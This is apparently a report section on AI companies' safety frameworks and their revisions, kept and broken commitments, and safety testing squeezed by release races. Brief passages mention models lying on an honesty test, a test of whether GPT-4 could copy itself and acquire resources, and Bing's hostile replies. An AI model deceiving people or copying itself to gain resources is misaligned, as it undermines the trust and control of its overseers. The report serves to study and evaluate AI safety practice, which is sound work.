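Karnofsky led the rewriting and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argued that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He had also wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and he thought the old policy had partly succeeded at this. Making a model hard to jailbreak takes work from many departments with other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have done it as well without a written requirement. The results for security were more mixed, because the effort to protect model weights may have drawn attention away from many smaller, duller improvements.

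Karnofsky thought the policy's higher levels were doing harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and he saw no way to build security that could withstand state attackers that quickly without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to a pause. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. The policy also made it harder to assess risks honestly, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had enormous consequences.

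This last argument is the strongest, and it should trouble people who favor strict commitments. A rule that heavily penalizes a company for reporting a danger gives it a reason not to report it. If Larkfield must stop for three years once a test comes back positive, everyone designing the test knows what a positive result would do to the company. One remedy is to weaken the penalty. Another is to have someone outside the company run the test and interpret the result, and version 3.0 goes only part of the way toward that.

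Anthropic officially attributed the new approach to a "collective action problem", in which each company would act more safely if the others did. Karnofsky, however, wrote that he did not think of the race as a coordination problem and did not find it plausible that other developers would match a slowdown. If he is right, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are unlikely to become industry practice without government involvement.

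### Whether it was a promise

Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Others thought the word "impression" greatly understated what Anthropic had done.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger had answered a critic in 2023 by quoting the pause commitment and accusing him of not having read it. Hubinger defended that answer after the rewrite, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said he had been replying to a complaint that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and that the policy did make this clear, though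 the company might later change the conditions. Habryka replied that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had commented on drafts, was more self-critical. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that the language of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He included himself among those who had shown poor judgment. He still preferred the new policy and said that precise thresholds set years in advance had led to bad priorities.

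Thomas also revealed that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring, and both still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The board did not approve the rewrite until shortly before its release, but for about a year, people who relied on the policy, including some deciding where to work, did not know that its central promise was in doubt.

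Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He accepted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to respond to rivals, but thought it had changed the terms. The old clause applied only if someone else had reached the threshold first or was about to, whereas Anthropic was now willing to reach it first. Even critics who wanted the company to stop generally did not want it to stop merely because the old policy required it. Habryka called that policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it.

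GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought it had given up less than it seemed. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But a pause would have been a believable warning to the world, and a report that admits to high risk while defending a release would not alarm people in the same way. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment caused alarm.

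### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, in December 2023. Under it, the company would rate models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards on, and would keep developing it only if it rated high or lower. The second rule amounted to a commitment to pause work on any model still rated critical after safeguards.

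The April 15, 2025 version has two capability levels. A model with high capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI reduced the main categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with several kinds of autonomous behavior, to a list of subjects for further research. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left that risk to its rules for users and model behavior.

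The 2025 version also dropped some testing requirements, including the beta's call for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had stopped promising, in most cases, to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original model seems to lack. Adler complained that OpenAI had left this change out of its published list of changes.

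The most debated addition was a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements on four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- it has concluded that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
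- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's 2024 clause. Anthropic could have used that clause when a rival was only on course to cross a threshold, and the clause set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because another poorly guarded model adds less risk when there are already several.

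OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. The conditions for using it include a public acknowledgment, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't formally done so. It is much weaker evidence that rivals haven't influenced OpenAI's decisions, because a company doesn't need the clause if it finds its existing safeguards sufficient or decides that a model is below the threshold.

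### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the framework, if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Under the February 2025 revision, its response might include a pause. DeepMind also wrote that some protections do society little good unless every developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but DeepMind's caused far less outcry, probably because DeepMind had never made a firm promise. The September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

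In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta made a more definite promise to stop developing any model whose risk was critical and could not be reduced, and not to release one whose risk was high. But a model's risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If another company's model could already do the same damage, Meta's might not count, so the definition could work much like a competitor clause.

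xAI issued a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and a fuller version that August. The later document contains numerical limits for release. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, for example, and must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Such limits are easy to check, but the second is remarkably lenient. xAI said it might shut down a system in an emergency, but made no promise comparable to Anthropic's to stop training until safeguards were ready.

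### Which way the changes went

The table sorts the main revisions by their effect on the company. A few entries are debatable, especially where a company changed a threshold and called the change a clarification.

| Revision | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Burden of proof moves to the company | Less frequent tests; wider competitor clause | Which attackers security must stop |
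| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for state weapons programs | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Two separate thresholds for AI research |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | None | Insiders with access to weights excluded | Definition of a sophisticated insider |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular Risk Reports; board approval for arguments based on rivals' risk | General pause commitment; security against states; lower AI research threshold | Which promises depend on rivals |
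| Anthropic 3.1–3.4 (April–July 2026) | Trust can demand outside review | Fewer staff see complete reports | Freedom to pause in other cases |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | AI self-improvement becomes a main category | Competitor clause; persuasion and some tests dropped | Two levels in place of four |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Manipulation added; more review of internal use | A hold becomes optional; some protections depend on rivals | Recommended security for each threshold |

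Most of the rules the companies tightened cover what they must study, write down or show to somebody, which are the least demanding steps on the ladder of restraint. The main exception is the burden of proof in Anthropic's version 2.0, which obliged the company to add expensive safeguards. The changes that loosened the frameworks mostly concern when a company would have to delay or stop.

### Competition, or the danger of pausing alone

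Anthropic cited competition as a reason for giving up its pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". People disagree about whether a company that cared only about safety would have done the same.

Pausing might have increased the total risk. Suppose Larkfield has a 60% chance of being first to build a very powerful AI, and its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If Larkfield isn't first, a careless rival will be, and the rival's system would carry a 20% risk. If only the first system matters, the total risk is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.20$, or 14%. Pausing to improve its safeguards would cut the risk from Larkfield's system to 4% but lower its chance of being first to 30%. The total risk would then be $0.3\times0.04+0.7\times0.20$, or about 15%, so the pause would make the world slightly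 less safe.

The result depends heavily on how much more dangerous the rival is. If the rival's system would carry a 12% risk, the same pause lowers the total from about 11% to just under 10%. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its competitors are considerably more dangerous than Anthropic, and every developer is inclined to believe that about the others. The example also ignores the possibility that a pause would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky thought people were more likely to see a pause as crying wolf while the evidence remained ambiguous, though he could imagine a future in which pausing alone as a warning was Anthropic's best option.

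A company's other choices offer some evidence about its motives. If Anthropic was worried about losing ground to careless rivals, we would expect it to keep its promise for cases where it had a long lead, and it did so in Appendix A. It also rewrote the policy before any model had forced it to. But a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should be pushing hard for regulation, and both GovAI and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had done less of this than its own reasoning implied it should. GovAI also suggested promises that would have put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability, but Anthropic made neither of these.

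The safety argument was probably sincere, and it may be correct. But a company that only wanted to keep up would have made the same argument and dropped the same promise, so outsiders can't treat the argument as a sign of restraint. For the forecasts, the result matters more than the motive. Pessimists expected companies to loosen rules that would slow them down, and the most safety-minded of the large developers loosened its most important rule about two years before its leaders thought it might apply. This counts less against Karnofsky and METR, who had wanted an escape clause from the start, than against Hubinger's plan to turn the companies' promises into law. Hubinger now says people should have less faith in that plan, because the regulation it depended on has become extremely unlikely.

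## Whether companies kept their commitments

AI companies have made two main sets of promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These are harder to withdraw quietly than a company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite whenever its board agrees.

### What they promised governments

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would:

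- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws;
- share information about dangers with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on new models;
- research risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises took effect at once and were meant to last until laws covered the same issues.

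The promise to publish reports is the easiest for outsiders to check. Companies said they would publish a report for each significant public release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. But the promise had two gaps that became important in 2025. It applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and it didn't say how soon a report had to appear.

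The Seoul commitments went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories, including xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

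So the signatories had made a pause commitment to the British and South Korean governments, whatever their own frameworks said. But the text also allowed their approaches to "evolve" if they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its general pause commitment in 2026, so it could argue that it had followed the agreed procedure. If that argument is right, a company can drop the most demanding promise in the document by publishing its reasons.

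Many signatories missed the deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 had not fulfilled every component of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. This test was stricter than checking whether a company had published anything, since the ten included Meta and xAI, which had both issued documents that month.

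Four more companies had signed by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework about AI that runs on its devices, and six had published none. Two of those six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

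### The White House promises, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that had signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. One indicator is whether a company gives access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

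The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models mostly got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

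Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir scores zero in their text and 100% in their table. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. These low scores are weak evidence of neglect, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

Two of the indicators on public reporting can be compared more fairly, since both cover what companies publish. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five had reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Pessimists would expect this pattern, in which companies keep the promises that also help sales and neglect the others.

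A company could score high even if the commitments didn't change what it did. OpenAI, for example, might have offered rewards for reporting flaws without its promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish regular reports on how they meet such commitments, partly so that outsiders could tell whether the promises made a difference.

### Three missing safety reports

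The study's evidence ends in December 2024. Over the next seven months, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released an important model without a safety report.

On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that Google still hadn't published a model card, its name for a system card, and that critics saw this as a violation of its public commitments. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini had already explained that the company considered the release "experimental".

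Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 2025, 22 days after launching the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the card was six pages long and that an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised to publish a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

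According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the first version of the model card did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added that third parties had tested the model, but did not name them. It published more technical reports by June, again without naming the testers or disclosing whether any government was involved. Google eventually said that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it. That August, Fortune (2025) reported on a letter in which British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments".

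Google could defend the delay on a technicality, because the White House commitments set no deadline for reports. Calling the model experimental was a much weaker defense, since anyone could use it. The clearest breach was probably Google's long silence about the role of governments, which it had promised in Seoul to explain. The episode is weak evidence against Shah's view that Google was more trustworthy about commitments than Anthropic or OpenAI.

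OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, while the argument about Gemini continued. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card. At first only software developers could use it. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, the company also argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Around the same time, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it promised to publish the results of its internal tests more often.

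Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what "the current industry frontier" means. If it means the best models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 needed a report, because it was better than GPT-4o, which had replaced GPT-4. If the frontier moves as models improve, only a model that beats everything already on sale needs one, and OpenAI did not break its promise. That reading would exempt most releases, including models with millions of users.

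xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A card followed in August, some weeks after the launch. The framework xAI published that month also left out specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. On tests of hacking ability, Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI could say that a draft isn't binding, but by then it had released a model that its own draft would have treated as dangerous.

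Publishing a report is the least demanding form of restraint. If companies miss such an easy promise when a launch is due, that is a bad sign for promises that would require them to postpone the launch. A missed promise doesn't show that the models were unsafe or untested, and Google said it had tested Gemini before release.

### Ratings of frameworks and companies

Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, also rated the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

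A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are therefore low partly because the standard is very demanding and partly because companies do not do what their competitors already do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

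Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the rating, predicted in 2023 that companies would adopt no ambitious policies unless governments intervened. He also helped write the standard on which the rating's criteria are based, so the top score of 34%, which seems to confirm his prediction, is not independent evidence for it. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether either connection affected them.

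The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to June 3. Anthropic again got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on preparing for existential risks, where no company got above a D+ in the published table.

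The reviewers also found that only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff. Other companies may do the same or worse without saying so.

The table compares the three sets of scores for some of the larger developers.

| Company | White House promises (to end of 2024) | SaferAI framework rating | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
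|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three columns. The order below them varies more. Meta came slightly ahead of Google in SaferAI's rating because it made more explicit commitments about modeling risks and monitoring released models. The framework rating predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

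### Careful companies and talkative ones

These scores mostly measure what companies disclose. In the White House study, a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept it. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

Suppose Larkfield makes ten promises, keeps nine and publishes evidence for four. Its rival also makes ten, keeps six and writes a blog post about each of the six. Because this method counts only promises with public evidence, Larkfield scores 40% and the rival 60%, although Larkfield kept more of its promises.

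SaferAI's rating is an even less direct measure of what companies did, because it covers only what their frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that promise a lot and don't follow through, and underrate careful companies that say little.

The Safety Index uses more kinds of evidence, including news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. But the Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also cannot judge how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Some of the index's indicators have little to do with keeping promises, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

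Disclosure still has some value as evidence. Critics can use published test results against a company, so a company with bad results has more reason to keep them private. Not publishing is therefore mildly suspicious, especially for something as easy to publish as a safety report.

California's SB 53 now lets the state fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small for these companies, but it gives them some reason to keep their commitments and also a reason to make them vaguer.

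### Outside compliance reviews

An independent reviewer with access to internal records could find out things that can't be learned from public documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for having an outside party check whether a company follows its own framework. Such a review doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough, so Larkfield could pass by faithfully following a very weak policy.

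Reviews are expected to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they know an auditor is coming. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. And a review could reassure competitors, whose distrust makes a race more dangerous.

The main objection is that reviewers might leak secrets or help somebody steal model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest limiting what each reviewer can see and logging the files they open. Reviews also take up managers' time, and staff may censor themselves in interviews. A favorable review that missed a serious problem would create false confidence.

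The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe is almost a formality. An accounting firm reads documents about how the company is organized, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any decisions to wait for the result. The most demanding version would require considerable restraint. Accountants and technical experts also examine the company's systems every year, and the company delays some of its work until it complies in the most important areas.

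Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews by May 2025, but a year later there was little public sign of them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with including outside checks in its framework, but one reviewer noted that its safety evaluations had "no independent audit". The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. When outsiders did test models, the developer often paid them or disclosed little about whether the testers were free to publish.

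### Why some companies keep more promises

Both forecasts are mainly about what AI companies in general will do, and much less about why one company would keep more of its promises than another under similar pressure.

In the White House study, the companies in the closest race had the best records. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. If competition were the whole explanation, the Forum's members should have done worse than the others. This is weak evidence against the pessimists, because the frontier developers are mostly large companies with staff who write such documents, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that barely build models.

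Comparing only frontier developers removes some of that problem, and the differences remain large. Anthropic and xAI compete for the same researchers, chips and customers, yet Anthropic got the highest grade in the Safety Index and xAI failed. In the race models, teams that are behind take more risks, which is a partial explanation because the three companies that failed mostly trail the leaders. Shah's argument that companies compete for researchers who care about safety may help explain Anthropic's grade, but xAI needs good researchers too. Founders' beliefs, company structure and national law could also matter, and nine companies are too few to separate these causes.

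The spread in grades matters because Anthropic's precautions, which earned a C+, offer little protection from a dangerous model released by a company that got an F.

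## Release decisions under competitive pressure

Competition from a rival can make a company's launch less safe even if the company keeps its safety commitments. Safety frameworks usually list the dangers a company must test for, but a test can take three days or three months, often depending on a launch date that executives chose for reasons unrelated to testing.

### How a rival's launch changes the date

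Suppose a competitor releases a model on March 3 that beats Larkfield's. Larkfield's next model is nearly finished.

1. Setting the date. Executives had planned to launch in late April. They now choose March 24, hoping to keep customers who are thinking of switching.
2. Fitting in the tests. Engineers will finish the model on March 17, which leaves a week. The testers wanted four. They can drop some tests, automate them, bring in more people or start on an unfinished version.
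3. Accepting the risk. On March 23 the testers report that they found nothing alarming, but had no time to check what the model could do with better tools. Someone with authority decides whether that is good enough.

By then a delay would mean canceling an event and disappointing customers, so the testers would need a stronger reason to stop the launch than in February. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

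Outsiders seldom know what launch date a company had planned before its rival acted, which makes it harder to show that rivalry sped up a real launch.

### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and chose not to release it. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying the company worried that a release would "kick off an arms race". He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and NDTV reported that the delay had lost the company a lead in the market.

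A chief executive's account of his own company's restraint, given more than three years later, deserves some suspicion. But Anthropic gave a similar account in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in the month of the launch. Anthropic wrote that it had used the first Claude for safety research and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This kind of restraint ends as soon as another developer releases a comparable model, whether or not the withheld model has become any safer.

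OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it feared that a race would lower safety standards. It also recruited forecasters to predict how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. They expected the launch to speed up development less if OpenAI waited another six months and announced the model more quietly. OpenAI did not delay the launch further.

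Reporters have since used those six months as the standard for judging later launches. During that time, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangers, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and make fewer factual errors. Reducing errors would have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI was unusually patient with this launch, but it still left little time to test the finished model. The testers worked on a series of versions. OpenAI's own staff attacked the launch version on March 10, four days before the release, though they had tested similar versions earlier. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it never had access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

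### Bing Chat and Bard

Within weeks, ChatGPT's success led Google to declare a "code red" over the threat to its search engine (TMTPost, *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*). On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard. The next day Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and began letting people use it.

The Bing chatbot gave some hostile or bizarre replies in long conversations, and within two weeks Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

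Two announcements a day apart, soon after a rival's success, are good evidence that competition influenced the dates. They don't show how long either company tested its chatbot. Microsoft's limit is better evidence of haste, because it was a simple precaution the company could have taken before launch. A few days of public use exposed a problem that Microsoft's testing had either missed or left unsolved.

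OpenAI was cautious about launching GPT-4, but Microsoft, its largest partner, released a version of it sooner. Microsoft confirmed in March that its chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along, so members of the public had been using the model for about five weeks before OpenAI officially launched it.

### One week for GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest known case of a company setting a release date and then fitting its safety tests to it. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal and based partly on three anonymous sources, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company had invited staff to a party celebrating the model before testing began. One source complained that nobody knew at that point whether the launch would be safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The launch was OpenAI's first major opportunity to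 apply its Preparedness Framework, and the testers compressed the evaluations into a single week.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and not the best way to do them. To prepare for it, the team rehearsed the tests before the model was ready and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

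In April the same employee had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because it let the testers reject the new version without canceling the event. But the testers had only a week, so the plan protected the public only from dangers they could find in that time.

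An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

It is less clear that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival. It launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests a connection, but the Post's sources attributed the deadline only to OpenAI's leaders. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a broader pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. A company can set itself such deadlines for many reasons, including revenue and publicity.

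### The response to DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 cost a fraction as much to train as OpenAI's comparable model, o1. Sam Altman praised R1 and called the new competition invigorating. He added, "We will pull up some releases," BGR reported.

OpenAI released its o3-mini model eleven days after R1 appeared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1. Together with Altman's statement, the report makes this look like a straightforward case of a rival hastening a launch.

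OpenAI's earlier schedule makes the launch of o3-mini much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's R1 rushed the company. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* points out that OpenAI had said in December that the model could be ready by the end of January, after outside researchers tested it. On January 17, before R1 came out, Altman thanked those researchers, said that OpenAI had finalized a version, and predicted a release in about "a couple of weeks". OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later. R1 may have moved the launch by a few days, but the outside testing had ended before R1 came out.

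Altman may have meant other models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of February, and METR received an earlier version only a week before launch. That is a short time for an outside evaluation, but nobody has shown that METR would have had longer if DeepSeek had not released R1.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days, and had given them fewer resources. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites the report's comparison of six months for GPT-4 with a matter of days for o3. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

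A GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, a detail repeated in The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*. Unless the tests had improved greatly since then, testers with a few days would probably have missed such abilities.

The complaints were about the quality of the tests as well as their length. OpenAI had said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned to bring out dangerous skills, such as helping with biological weapons. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. It had also run some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished. Outsource Accelerator quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated".

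OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released. It said there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning tests, but that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

OpenAI released o3 five days after the report, and METR publicly confirmed part of the complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying it tested the model "in a relatively short time", using only simple supporting software. METR expected that the model would have scored higher with more testing effort, so its results were closer to a minimum estimate of what o3 could do than to a measurement of its limits.

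Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's six months included a lot of work other than testing, and its testers also spent much of their time on unfinished versions. The anonymous complaints are still hard to dismiss, because a named outside tester agreed that time was short.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it topped the industry's rankings. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

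GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. TMTPost relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI had originally planned to release it later in December but moved the date up to December 9. This is one of the few cases where both the old and new planned release dates were reported, though they come from unnamed sources. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a delay to improve the model, though their request may have had nothing to do with safety.

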